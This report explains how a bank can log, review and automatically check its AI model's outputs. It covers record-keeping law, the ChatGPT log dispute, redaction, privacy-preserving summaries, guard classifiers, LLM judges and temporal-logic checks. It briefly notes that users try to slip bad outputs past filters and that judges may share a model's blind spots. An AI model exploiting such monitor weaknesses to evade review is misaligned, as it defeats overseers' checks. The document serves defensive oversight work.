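Teams that skip checks on AI outputs are nearly three times as likely to report a regulatory fine, according to *Compliance teams failing to check their own AI outputs, says report* (Hodge, Compliance Week, November 2026). This correlation does not prove that reading outputs prevents fines.

The figure almost certainly comes from a survey by Enhesa, a company that tracks regulatory changes for businesses. EHS Today's *Skipping AI Review of Compliance Results in Higher Fines* (2026) uses nearly the same words and gives the numbers. Enhesa surveyed 273 senior decision makers in compliance, risk, safety, legal and sustainability roles at multinationals with at least 5,000 employees. Of the teams that skip verification entirely, 37% reported a fine, compared with 13% of the other teams.

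The teams in the survey were asking AI systems what regulations required of their own companies, which is a different use from the bank's assistant. Of these teams, 40% always or often acted on the guidance without expert review, a figure also reported in *Teams that skip AI output verification accuracy suffer for it* (Wright, 2026). A company that misunderstands a regulation may break it everywhere it operates, which is a different kind of risk from giving one customer a wrong answer.

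The comparison also shows only a correlation. An understaffed team may skip checks and miss filing deadlines, and the missed deadlines could cause the fines. Companies in heavily regulated industries may be fined more often and have more guidance than they can check. Some teams may have started checking because of a fine, which would make the benefit of checking look smaller than it is.

The size of the gap may be uncertain too. If, for illustration, 27 of the 273 teams skipped verification entirely and 10 of them reported a fine, the rate would be 37%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 19% to 58%. Enhesa also has a commercial interest in persuading companies to take regulatory information seriously. Checking guidance plausibly prevents some fines, but a convincing test would have to follow similar teams over time or randomly assign which ones check.

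### What people do better

The stronger case for manual review is that people notice problems nobody told them to look for. After MATRI's launch, the team reviewed its conversations every week. After filtering out duplicates, greetings and similar messages, they looked for missed emergencies and needless warnings, as well as calculation errors, slow replies and answers that ignored what the user had said earlier. They recorded recurring patterns with examples and recommended changes. When they found a new kind of failure, they changed the review procedure to look for it.

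Jha and colleagues used this review to find recurring failures, not to estimate a failure rate, for which it would have been badly suited. If 400 of the bank's customers received the same wrong fee, removing duplicates might leave one example. That would be enough for a reviewer to report the problem, but the count would be far too low. Changing the procedure would also make weekly counts hard to compare. The bank should therefore keep this kind of exploratory reading separate from its random sample.

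Experts' comments also changed how the MATRI team defined a good answer. The team first judged answers only on correctness, completeness, clarity and cultural fit. It then expanded these four criteria to 13, including whether the assistant admitted uncertainty, answered in the user's language and avoided unnecessary information. Several of the new criteria overlapped, which made scoring inconsistent, so the team later reorganised them into eight. The bank can expect to revise its own rules in a similar way once people start reading real outputs.

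Automated checks also depend on manual review, because the bank needs labels from people to tell whether an automated judge is right. An early version of MATRI's judge agreed with the experts only 68.3% of the time. It penalised the assistant for saying "I don't know", rewarded fluent but unsupported claims, and marked India-specific guidelines as wrong. Without the experts' labels, the assistant's designers might have learned to prefer confident errors.

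Manual review can also make a named person accountable for an output. DLA Piper's *FDA warning letter highlights risks of using AI in drug manufacturing* (2026) describes a company that relied on an AI agent for procedures and specifications. Its staff told US inspectors they had not known about certain legal requirements because the agent's output had not included them. The Food and Drug Administration replied that an authorised member of the company's quality unit must review and approve such outputs. Its regulations make that unit responsible for approving or rejecting procedures that affect a drug's identity, strength, quality or purity.

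However, a signature does not guarantee a careful check. PharmTech (2026) calls the agency's requirement a low bar and argues that research on how people treat automated output gives little reason for confidence in the requirement. The bank also has far too many outputs for someone to approve each one, but it can make one person responsible for the instructions and another for the monthly sample. The second person should report the number of outputs read as well as the failures found, since a sample with no failures means little without that number.

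## Keeping and reading logs within the law

Reviewers can read only the outputs that the bank has stored. Some laws require the bank to keep logs, while others limit how long it may keep them and who may read them. Both kinds of law can apply to the same conversation, so the bank should decide what to store before the first customer uses the assistant.

### Duties to monitor and keep records

If the bank has an American brokerage arm, FINRA's rules cover what the assistant tells that arm's customers. Rule 3110 requires each firm to have a reasonably designed supervisory system suited to its business, and the rules on communications and recordkeeping are also binding. *GenAI*, a chapter of FINRA's 2026 oversight report, describes these rules but lists monitoring prompts, responses and outputs only as something firms "may want to consider". Its other suggestions include storing prompt and output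 logs, tracking which model version the firm used and when, and having people check outputs regularly for errors and bias.

A firm that skipped everything on the list would not automatically break a rule, but it would struggle to show that its supervision was reasonably designed if it had never looked at what its assistant told customers. Securities and Exchange Commission Rule 17a-4 also requires brokers to keep communications about their business for at least three years, which probably includes every answer the assistant gives about a fund. A reviewer can't tell from the answer alone which model wrote it or which page it came from.

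FINRA released its 2026 report on 9 December 2025 and describes it as a resource that firms can use to strengthen their compliance programmes (Debevoise, *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report*, 2025). *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026) reports that 25% of member firms have told FINRA they use generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier. The 2027 report, released on 7 December 2026, gives particular attention to AI agents, which carry out tasks with little or no human involvement. It suggests that firms keep detailed activity logs, establish clear authority to shut an agent down, and give agents no access to trading, payment or account-modification systems. The bank assistant can block a lost card, so it may already conflict with the last of these suggestions.

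The EU AI Act sets firmer logging duties, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. An assistant that explains fees and blocks lost cards is probably not high-risk, but it would be if the bank used it to assess customers' creditworthiness.

A high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life, in enough detail to help people identify risks and monitor how the system works. For most systems, the Act does not list the fields to record or require the full text of each output. The provider and the deployer must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Banks keep these logs as part of the records that financial services law already requires. The deployer must also monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. The provider must carry out post-market monitoring,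 which means collecting and analysing data on the system's performance, including some from deployers, under a written plan.

The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed these duties. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates, such as toys.

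California has a more specific duty for companion chatbots under SB 1119, which the governor signed on 10 September 2026. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces the text. From July 2027, an operator must preserve certain conversations for at least three years if it has notified a parent about a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, or if it knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations. The duty covers any record that indicates serious self-harm or a risk of it, and the operator may not delete the child's account in the meantime. Large operators will also need independent safety audits from 2029 and must keep the audit paperwork while the chatbot is deployed and for five years afterwards.

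SB 1119 sets no general retention period for conversations, so an operator that deletes everything after 30 days and learns of a death in the sixth week may have nothing left to preserve. SB 1119 does not cover the bank assistant, because the law takes its definition of a companion chatbot from California's *SB 243*, which excludes bots used only for customer service.

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). The threshold is 45 million average monthly users in the EU. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, put the number of EU users of ChatGPT's search function at 159.1 million. By January 2027 OpenAI must start to assess and reduce risks from the service as a whole, including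 the spread of illegal content and harm to minors, elections and fundamental rights. The designation also requires OpenAI to undergo independent audits, give outsiders access to data and publish transparency reports.

The Digital Services Act requires OpenAI to keep the documents supporting each risk assessment for at least three years, but it does not require OpenAI to keep every conversation for that long. The bank would not take on these duties by building its assistant on an OpenAI model.

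### Limits on keeping and reading logs

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the bank needs a specific purpose for storing personal data. It may store only what that purpose requires, and it must delete or anonymise the data once they are no longer needed for it. The regulation sets no fixed retention period. Checking answers against the bank's written rules and investigating complaints, most of which arrive within six months, could be a sufficient purpose, but the chance that the data may be useful is not. If the bank later wanted to use the logs to decide which customers to offer loans, it would have to show that this was compatible with the original purpose or find a separate legal basis.

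Data minimisation is the requirement to store no more data than necessary. It doesn't rule out storing full text, because a reviewer can't judge an answer about a fee from metadata such as its length and time. But suppose a bank's software puts a customer's entire account history into the prompt when she asks for her balance. Deleting the history from the log would leave reviewers with an incomplete record of what the model received. Putting only the balance into the prompt would be better, because the log would then be complete and less sensitive.

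Customers also volunteer information that the bank didn't ask for. Someone explaining a missed payment may mention cancer treatment, and the GDPR sets stricter conditions for health data. Customers can ask for a copy of their data and sometimes for its erasure, although the bank can refuse to erase a record that it must keep by law or needs for a legal claim.

If the bank's own staff use an assistant, its logs also record what they asked, when they worked and how often they needed help. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights found that Romania had failed to protect the privacy of a man whose employer had read his workplace messages. The Romanian courts had not established whether the employer had warned him in advance about the monitoring and its extent. New York State requires employers to give new staff written notice of electronic monitoring. In Germany,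 a works council, which employees elect, has a say over technology that can monitor their behaviour or performance. Its say may extend to secretly adding known failures to a reviewer's queue, because this tests the reviewer as well as the review process.

American wiretap laws are another risk. California's Invasion of Privacy Act of 1967 allows damages of $5,000 per violation, and plaintiffs use it against companies whose chat or phone software sends conversations to an outside vendor. In *Ambriz v. Google*, people who had phoned companies such as Verizon alleged that Google's AI software had listened to their calls without consent. In February 2025 a federal judge let the case proceed, partly because Google was capable of using the calls for its own purposes, whether or not it did. Another judge took a similar view in August 2025 in *Taylor v. ConverseNow*, a case about automated pizza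 orders. Neither decision found that anyone had broken the law. Some other judges have treated a vendor that only records for its client as part of the client.

Claims from 1,000 Californian customers, at $5,000 each, could cost the bank $5 million. The bank can reduce this risk by telling customers before their first message that it records the chat and that an outside vendor processes it. The contract should also forbid the vendor from using the text for its own purposes, though under the reasoning in *Ambriz* this may not be enough.

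Some deployers choose contracts under which the vendor keeps no conversation content. This protects customers if someone breaks into the vendor's systems, but it makes the bank's log the only copy. If the bank's logging software fails for an afternoon, nobody can recover that afternoon's answers. The bank should therefore compare the number of outputs with the number of log entries every day and investigate any difference.

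### The dispute over ChatGPT's logs

Plaintiffs may seek a model's logs as evidence. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023 over the use of its articles. Other newspapers and authors brought similar claims, and the combined case covers 16 lawsuits (National Law Review, 2026). The plaintiffs wanted ChatGPT's logs because the outputs could show how often it reproduced their work.

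OpenAI normally erased deleted chats within 30 days. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered it to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, including chats that users had deleted. OpenAI objected that most of these users had nothing to do with the lawsuit, but the district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld the order in June. The order did not affect business customers with zero-retention agreements, but a bank using OpenAI's standard developer service would have had its customers' conversations stored longer than it had planned. The duty to preserve newly deleted chats ended on 26 September 2025, but OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already preserved.

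The parties also disagreed about how many conversations OpenAI should hand over. The plaintiffs first demanded 1.4 billion, according to OpenAI's own account, *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*. They later asked for 120 million, and OpenAI negotiated this down to 20 million, according to Сизов (2026), *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT* (in Ukrainian). These were a random sample of conversations from December 2022 to November 2024.

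OpenAI then proposed to search the sample and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' work. It told the court that 99.99% of the sample had nothing to do with the case, which would leave about 2,000 conversations. On 7 November 2025 Wang ordered the company to produce all 20 million conversations. In early December she refused to reconsider, because OpenAI had not shown how users' privacy was at risk given the safeguards, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025).

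Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists three safeguards the judge relied on. The sample was a small part of the tens of billions of logs OpenAI held, OpenAI would remove identifying details, and a protective order limited what the plaintiffs could do with the text. She also reasoned that conversations without the plaintiffs' content could be relevant to OpenAI's defence of fair use, an American rule that permits some copying without a licence.

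There is also a statistical argument for handing over the whole sample. If 2,000 of 20 million random conversations contain copied articles, the rate is 0.01%. With only those 2,000, the plaintiffs could not have calculated the rate or checked how many such conversations OpenAI's search had missed.

Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026. MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026) quotes his view that Wang had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the relevance of the documents. He also rejected the plan to hand over only search results, according to the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. OpenAI complied, and says its access controls are meant to stop the Times from copying or printing material that isn't directly relevant.

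OpenAI's privacy objection had some merit, because removing a name does not always hide the identity of a person who has described a rare illness and the small town where she lives. But critics pointed out that OpenAI had chosen to store the conversations. In Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*, Ryan Kriger of the University of Vermont argues that data minimisation includes not keeping data longer than necessary.

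In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million output logs from before the company introduced a filter against reproducing protected books and articles, as Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports. She postponed a decision on penalties against OpenAI.

On 9 July the news organisations again asked for penalties, accusing OpenAI of deleting logs and of concealing for two years that it could search its training data and outputs for their work, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. Their lawyers relied partly on testimony from an OpenAI employee, according to *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026). The plaintiffs alleged that OpenAI had already built a database of about 78 million anonymised conversations before the Times sued, and had used it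 to study how far ChatGPT infringed other authors' rights. According to Сизов, they also alleged that the 20 million conversations they received were so heavily redacted that the court found them unusable.

By 2 November 2026, both sides were waiting for a summary judgment ruling, which could decide much of the case without a trial. The publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026).

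A customer could sue the bank over a misquoted repayment fee, although the bank is unlikely to face a demand for 20 million conversations. The bank would then have to stop deleting relevant logs, so it should be able to suspend deletion only for conversations about early repayment between certain dates. If its software can only switch deletion on or off for everything, one claim could force it to store a million more conversations every month until the case ends.

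### What to record

To reconstruct one of the bank assistant's outputs, a later reader needs roughly the following fields.

| Field | What a later reader uses it for |
|---|---|
| Output and conversation identifiers, with the time | Finding the answer a customer complains about |
| Deployment, channel and country | Deciding which rules and laws applied |
| Version of the standing instructions | Seeing what staff had told the model to do that day |
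| The full prompt, as the model received it | Checking which earlier messages the model had |
| Text and version of each retrieved document | Telling an outdated page from an invented fact |
| Tool calls, with their inputs and results | Confirming that the assistant really blocked the card |
| Model requested, model that answered, and settings | Connecting a run of failures to a change of model |
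| Codes for the logged-in customer and the owner of each record | Finding one customer's data in another's answer |
| The model's original output and the text the customer received | Seeing what a filter blocked or changed |
| Results of automated checks, with judge and rule versions | Explaining why the software let an output through |
| Reviewers' decisions and reasons | Treating similar outputs in the same way |
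| Deletion date and any legal hold | Knowing how long the entry must stay |

Saving the prompt exactly as the model received it helps reviewers avoid a common mistake, blaming the model for ignoring information that was missing from its prompt. In a long conversation, the software may drop the earliest messages to save space. If a customer mentioned at the start that her loan had a fixed rate, and the software removed that message before the model answered, a reviewer who reads the whole conversation may think the model ignored her.

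Disk space is rarely a reason to leave fields out of the log. If each entry contained 20 kilobytes of text, a month's log would take up about 20 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. The bank can save more space by storing each version of the standing instructions once and referring to it by number. The harm that a leak could cause matters more than disk space, and it grows with every extra month of conversations the bank keeps.

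### Letting reviewers see less

The bank can remove personal details before anyone reads a conversation. A program first searches for patterns such as account numbers and postcodes. A language model or smaller classifier then looks for names, addresses and other details without a fixed format. The software replaces each detail with a label, such as "Customer A", and uses the same label throughout the conversation. The bank keeps the original in a separate store with tighter access controls.

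Redaction software will miss some details. If 200,000 of the month's conversations contained a name and the software missed 2% of them, reviewers could still see names in 4,000 conversations. Redaction can also hide the failures reviewers are looking for. If the software replaces every amount of money with "amount", nobody can check whether a fee was right. If it replaces every name with "customer", a reviewer cannot see that the assistant gave one person another's balance. The bank should leave fees visible and give different people different labels. Even then, a reviewer may miss an insult that depends on a customer's name or nationality.

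Redacted logs usually remain personal data for the bank, which can look up the originals, but they may not be personal data for an outside reviewing firm. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice held that this depends on whether the recipient can realistically identify the people concerned.

Restricted roles limit access further. Most reviewers see only redacted text. A few can open the original, but they must give a reason, and the software records who looked at what. If reviewers needed the original for 5% of the month's 10,890 flagged outputs, the small group would open about 545 conversations. Passing outputs to this group slows the review, and the first reviewer may not realise that a redacted detail matters. For example, redaction may hide that the balance in an answer belongs to another customer, so software should compare the customer codes before the output reaches the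 queue.

Shorter retention also reduces exposure, but the bank has to leave time for complaints. Air Canada took almost three months to admit that its chatbot had misled Moffatt. With a 30-day limit, the airline would have deleted its copy of the conversation long before then.

Suppose the bank keeps everything for six months and flagged outputs for three years. About eleven in twelve flags are wrong, so when a reviewer finds a flagged output acceptable, that output should go back to the six-month limit. The long-term archive would then grow by about 900 failures a month. But the bank could not use an archive of failures alone to work out how common they were, or how an old month would have scored under a new rule. So it should also keep a random sample of 10,000 outputs a month for three years, redacted where possible.

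Under this plan, the bank would hold about 6.3 million outputs at a time instead of 36 million. The main loss would be records of the failures that the judge misses. Of the 100 it misses each month, about 99 would be gone after six months, and a customer who complained later would have to supply her own copy. The bank would still have to keep any answers that count as brokerage communications for three years.

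Automated summaries let staff look for patterns without reading individual conversations. Anthropic described an early system of this kind, Clio, in December 2024. A model first writes a short description of each conversation, with instructions to leave out personal details. Software converts each description into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups similar descriptions. A model gives each group a title and a summary. The system discards groups with too few conversations or users, and another model checks the remaining summaries for private information. Finally, the system arranges the groups into broader topics that staff can browse.

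In a test on about 20,000 invented conversations, Clio recovered the mix of topics with 94% accuracy. Anthropic also used it to find a network of accounts producing spam for search engines, although their individual requests looked harmless. At the bank, a similar system might reveal that complaints about early repayment had tripled in a week. But a summary such as "customers ask about repayment fees" wouldn't show whether the answers were right, and a reviewer couldn't use it to check their exact wording against the product sheet.

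Clio's protection depends on models following instructions to omit private details, and nothing guarantees that they always will. Later systems use differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one conversation can affect the published result. Let D and D′ be two sets of conversations that are identical except that one contains an extra conversation. A randomised procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

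Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

and the same holds with D and D′ swapped. If ε is 0.1, adding a conversation can make any result at most about 10.5% more likely. If ε is 1, it can make a result up to 2.7 times as likely, which is weaker protection. A customer with many conversations is also less well protected unless the bank limits how many of them it includes.

Software can publish a count with this guarantee by adding random noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε. If ε is 1, the noise is between −3 and 3 about 95% of the time. A count of 400 customers who received the same wrong fee would probably be published as a number between 397 and 403, which is accurate enough to act on, but a count of two could be published as zero or five.

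Summaries are harder to protect than counts, because a model might copy a detail from one conversation. Urania, which Google researchers published in 2025, avoids this by never showing the conversations to the model that writes the summaries. It groups the conversations with a method that adds noise, then extracts a few keywords from each one. It counts the keywords in each group, again with noise, and gives the model only the most common ones. Urania's guarantee adds a small allowance, usually written δ, to the right-hand side of the inequality.

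Keywords don't show how the words were related. "Fee", "waiver" and "hardship" might come from conversations in which the assistant offered a waiver or from ones in which it wrongly refused. These systems also hide rare events, because they protect individuals by adding noise and dropping small groups. The 400 customers with the same wrong fee would probably form a visible group, but a single customer who received someone else's balance would not appear. To find that output, the bank has to run a check on each conversation separately.

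## Checking every output automatically

The bank has to check all 1,000,000 outputs to find one customer who received another customer's balance. Automated checks range from word searches, which need very little computation, to language models that compare each answer with a written rule and may take several seconds. Word searches miss failures that depend on meaning, and language models can flag more outputs than the bank's staff can review.

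### Patterns, personal data and copied text

The simplest check searches each output for particular words or phrases, such as "guaranteed return". It has the same weaknesses as Aesthetify's keyword filter, but it runs almost instantly, gives the same result every time, and shows staff exactly why it flagged an output.

A pattern rule describes the shape of a piece of text, such as 16 digits in a row. This rule flags reference numbers as well as payment card numbers, but a program can use arithmetic to rule out most numbers that aren't from cards. It doubles every other digit, starting with the second-last and moving left, and subtracts 9 from any result above 9. It then adds these results to the digits it didn't double. For a real card number, the total is a multiple of 10. Only one in ten random numbers passes this test, so it removes about 90% of the false flags.

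The detectors used to redact personal details can also help find privacy failures, but the software must then determine whose details they are. If 200,000 of the month's outputs contain a customer's name or balance, nearly all will have gone to the right person. The software should therefore compare each detail with the logged-in customer's record and flag only the mismatches. It will still flag some harmless outputs, such as one that names the other holder of a joint account. It will also miss outputs that reveal something private without a name or number, such as "the previous tenant at your address fell behind after losing her job".

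To find copied text, software cuts each protected work into overlapping runs of, say, eight words and stores a code for each run. It does the same with the output and counts the matches. A 300-word output has 293 runs, and if 100 in a row match one newspaper article, the model almost certainly copied from it. Standard legal wording also produces matches, so the bank should exclude its own terms and conditions. Shorter runs would catch more reworded copies but would also match everyday phrases. The software can't detect copying from works that the bank doesn't hold.

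Ordinary programs can check many rules. In *PROBE*, Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested a simulated flight-booking assistant against 20 rules and could write programs to check 16 of them. These included checks for prices in currencies other than dollars, text shaped like passport numbers and bookings to restricted destinations. The programs could read the assistant's tool calls and the flight database as well as its replies, so they depended on good records.

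### Guard classifiers

A guard classifier is a smaller model trained to recognise set categories of unwanted text, such as violence or hate speech. It computes a probability for each category, and the software flags the output if any probability exceeds a threshold. This usually takes a fraction of a second. But developers mostly train these models on general harms, so they may not flag an answer that gives the wrong repayment fee.

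Bloomberg's *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services* (2025) tested four early guard classifiers on 7,340 outputs from financial question-answering systems. Testers had tried to provoke bad answers, and annotators marked 772 of the outputs as unsafe. Depending on the classifier and its instructions, 0% to 25% of the unsafe outputs were caught, and 18% to 47% of flags were correct. Adding financial categories to the instructions helped little. It raised the recall of one classifier, ShieldGemma, from 2% to 25%, but ShieldGemma then wrongly flagged 32.8% of 649 ordinary business questions, up from none.

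Newer classifiers also struggle with rules that their training did not cover. Dou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FinGuard*, built a test from Chinese financial regulations, with 1,020 pairs of questions and responses that three experts labelled. They scored models by F1, which combines precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

General guard classifiers scored between 19% and 73% on the responses. Both extremes came from Qwen3Guard, which has a loose and a strict setting for controversial content. GPT-5.1, a much larger general model, scored 64%. A small model that Dou and colleagues trained on examples generated from the regulations scored 85%. About one in eleven of the non-compliant responses followed a harmless question, so checking only customers' questions would have missed them.

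The small model also adapted to rules from new sources. After further training based on ten unfamiliar policy documents, its F1 on 100 test questions rose from 68% to 94%, which corresponds to flagging 88 of them instead of 52. However, all 100 questions broke the rules, so the test could not detect false positives, and a model that flagged everything would have scored 100%.

*OmniCompliance-100K* (2026) reports an even wider gap between guard classifiers and general models. Llama Guard 3 averaged 28% across the paper's tests and 25% on the EU's data protection regulation. The best general model, GLM-4.5, averaged about 90% on company policies and 94% on major laws.

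Like precision, F1 depends on how common failures are. In *FinGuard*, 31% of the responses were failures, compared with 0.1% at the bank. The bank's judge would have an F1 of about 94% on a test with *FinGuard*'s failure rate, but its F1 on the bank's own traffic is 15%.

### Comparison with approved sources

None of the checks described so far can detect a wrong fee. To do that, software has to extract the claim from the output, find the matching entry in an approved source, and compare the two. If the output contains "the fee is 0.4%" and the product sheet for that fund lists 0.48%, a program can flag the difference. Conditions are harder to check, because a model has to assess whether "you can withdraw whenever you like" agrees with a paragraph about 90 days' notice.

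The comparison can go wrong at each step. The software may look up the wrong fund, or the approved sheet may itself be out of date. Omissions are a particular problem because an answer such as "Yes, you can withdraw" contains no figure to look up, so the software has to start from the sheet and work out which of its conditions the answer should have included. The bank can reduce the work by having the assistant insert fees directly from a database instead of writing them itself. A wrong figure can then come only from the database or from choosing the wrong product.

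### Judges with a written rule

A judge can read any documents it needs along with the output and give a reason for its label. Staff can change the rule without training a new model, so a judge is well suited to rules like the bank's four tests for misleading investment information. But judges do not always apply written rules correctly.

In *SafePyramid*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) gave models 1,000 conversations, each with a written policy, and asked which rules the conversation broke. The simplest policies had about 16 independent rules, and the conversations broke five or six of them on average. GPT-5.5 named exactly the right set in 54.0% of these cases. It did so in 35.3% of cases when the policies also contained exceptions and conditions, and in 12.9% when they used invented concepts that the model had to learn from the policy.

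This test is stricter than the bank needs for most purposes, because a judge that detects only one of two broken rules still marks the output as a failure. Language models also wrote the conversations and policies, although experts who checked a sample agreed with more than 90% of the labels. Developers have since released stronger models, but the kinds of mistake are still instructive. With simple rules, models often matched keywords without checking who had made a claim. GPT-5.5, for example, sometimes treated a statement that the chatbot had quoted or denied as one the chatbot endorsed. Models also tended to apply exceptions too readily. At the bank, a judge might apply a fee waiver because the word "hardship" appears, even though the waiver is only for customers whom staff have formally assessed.

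Checking one rule at a time helped smaller models a great deal. When GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, a guard model that accepts written policies, read the whole policy, it named the right set of rules for only 2.0% of the policies with exceptions. The figure rose to 42.3% when Zhang and colleagues asked about each rule separately and included the related rules. GPT-5.5's score rose from 35.3% to 51.5% on policies with exceptions but fell from 54.0% to 47.8% on simple ones.

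GPT-5.5 also refused in 7.9% of cases when it read whole policies, and the scores exclude those cases. Many of the conversations concerned sensitive subjects such as sexual content, so a judge reading bank chats would probably refuse less often. But the bank should still have a person review any output the judge refuses to label, because treating a refusal as a pass would hide some of the worst outputs.

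*PROBE* gives a more worrying result. Four of its 20 rules needed some understanding of the conversation, such as whether the assistant had got explicit confirmation before changing a booking. Mishra and colleagues used a judge for these four, then compared it with two people on 207 cases:

| | People: violation | People: no violation |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: violation | 38 | 121 |
| Judge: no violation | 4 | 44 |

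The judge marked 77% of the cases as violations, while the people marked 20%. The judge's recall was 90%, the same as that of the bank's judge, but its false positive rate was 73% (121 of 165). At that rate, the bank would receive about 733,000 flags a month, and only about one in 800 would be a real failure, which is little better than picking outputs at random.

The two people co-wrote the study, but they disagreed on only one of the original 208 cases, so the rules were probably clear enough. The judge's labels were also consistent, with more than 90% staying the same when Mishra and colleagues repeated its checks on 50 conversations. A judge can therefore give the same answer twice and still be wrong most of the time.

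The results differed greatly by rule. The judge was right 65% of the time when it reported that the assistant had failed to mention an upgrade, but never when it reported a missing confirmation. The assistant rarely changed a booking, so there was usually nothing to confirm. A program that checked the tool records for a booking change avoided this mistake. The bank should likewise measure precision and recall separately for each rule, and check the tool records to see whether the assistant blocked a card.

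### Rules about the order of events

Some rules concern several steps of a conversation. For example, the assistant must not block a card until the customer has confirmed. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) splits the checking of such a rule between a language model and a separate program. The model labels what happened at each step, such as "customer confirms" or "assistant blocks card". The program then applies the rule to the labels, using a formal language called linear temporal logic.

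Let b mean that the assistant blocks the card and c that the customer confirms. The rule is

(¬b U c) ∨ □¬b

In words, either no block happens until a confirmation, or no block ever happens. ("U" stands for "until", ¬ for "not", ∨ for "or" and □ for "always".) After each step, the program rewrites the rule to state what the rest of the conversation must satisfy. A greeting leaves the rule unchanged. If the customer then confirms, the rule becomes "true" and the program reports that the conversation has satisfied it. If a block comes first, the rule becomes "false" and the program reports a violation and the step that caused it. Until one of these happens, the result stays undecided.

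This precision exposes gaps in how people write rules. Under the formula above, one confirmation would allow the assistant to block any number of cards, so the bank needs a new rule for each card. An unfinished conversation can't break the rule "A customer who reports fraud must eventually reach a person", because the handover might still happen. Replacing "eventually" with "within three messages" would fix that.

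Alamdari and colleagues tested the method on logs of models delivering parcels, cooking and doing science experiments in simulated worlds. Small models that only labelled events, combined with the logic program, matched or beat the largest models acting as judges. Giving the judges correct labels for every step did not reliably help, suggesting they struggled with the order of events. In a separate test, models had to decide whether one event had followed another. Smaller models began to fail when the events were about ten steps apart. The largest models could apply simple rules across much longer gaps but were less accurate on more complex rules.

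The comparison somewhat favours the logic program, because the correct answers came from the same formulas the program uses, while the judges read the rules in ordinary English. The mathematical guarantee also assumes perfect labels. If the labelling model labels "OK, but what happens to my direct debits?" as a confirmation, the program will pass a block that the customer never approved.

The bank can avoid some of these labelling errors by recording confirmations as data. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026), in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, used programmed rules to find violations in the records of AI agents. On a customer-service test, the rules caught 18% of the runs with a violation. This rose to 60% when the researchers added a step in which the agent asked for approval and stored the customer's answer in a fixed format. Across three tests, the share caught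 rose from 63.6% to 79.8%, while false alarms rose only from 6.7% to 7.4% of the runs without a violation. Most false alarms occurred because a user had authorised something in ordinary text that the rules could not read. One of the programs checked a log of 10,000 records in about a third of a second.

### What a flag means at the bank

The bank's judge flags 10,890 outputs a month, of which 900 are failures, and misses another 100. The low precision of 8.3% is easiest to understand in odds. Before the judge reads an output, the odds that it is a failure are 1 to 999. A flag multiplies these odds by the judge's recall divided by its false positive rate:

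(1/999) × (90%/1%) = 90/999 ≈ 1/11

A flag is strong evidence of a failure, but failures are so rare that a flagged output is still about 11 times as likely to be acceptable as to be a failure. For half the flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall from 1% to 0.09% with no loss of recall.

An output that the judge passes has about a 1 in 9,900 chance of being a failure, so the judge's approval is also informative. But the bank would know about the 100 missed failures only if people also read some of the unflagged outputs. At two minutes each, reviewing the flagged outputs alone takes 363 hours, which is more work than two full-time staff can do. Some users try to get bad outputs past automated filters, so recall may be lower in operation than in tests.

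The bank might try to improve the judge by rewriting its instructions, but this may do little to help it tell bad outputs from good ones. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) studied 13 models that had to refuse unsafe requests. Different instructions changed how readily the models refused much more than how well they told unsafe requests from safe ones. Judges label text instead of refusing requests, but changing their instructions could easily have the same effect.

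The two effects can be separated with a measure called d′ (d-prime). It assumes that the judge's scores for failures and for acceptable outputs form two bell curves of equal width, and it measures the distance between their centres:

d′ = z(recall) − z(false positive rate)

Here z converts a share into a number of standard deviations. For the bank's judge, d′ is 1.28 + 2.33 = 3.61. If the bank adds "be strict" to the judge's instructions and recall rises to 95% while d′ stays the same, the false positive rate rises to about 2.5%. The bank then catches 50 more failures but receives about 15,000 more false flags. It should check that d′ has gone up before adopting new instructions.

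### When judges share a blind spot

The bank can also improve the results by using several judges. Suppose three judges each have 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate, and the bank flags an output if at least two of them do. If their errors were independent, they would catch 972 failures and wrongly flag about 300 outputs, giving a precision of 77%.

Models' errors are unlikely to be independent, because the models are trained on much of the same text. If that text contains a common misconception about early repayment fees, the assistant may repeat it and all three judges may accept it. The risk is greatest when the judge and the assistant are versions of the same model, since whatever caused the assistant's error probably affects the judge too.

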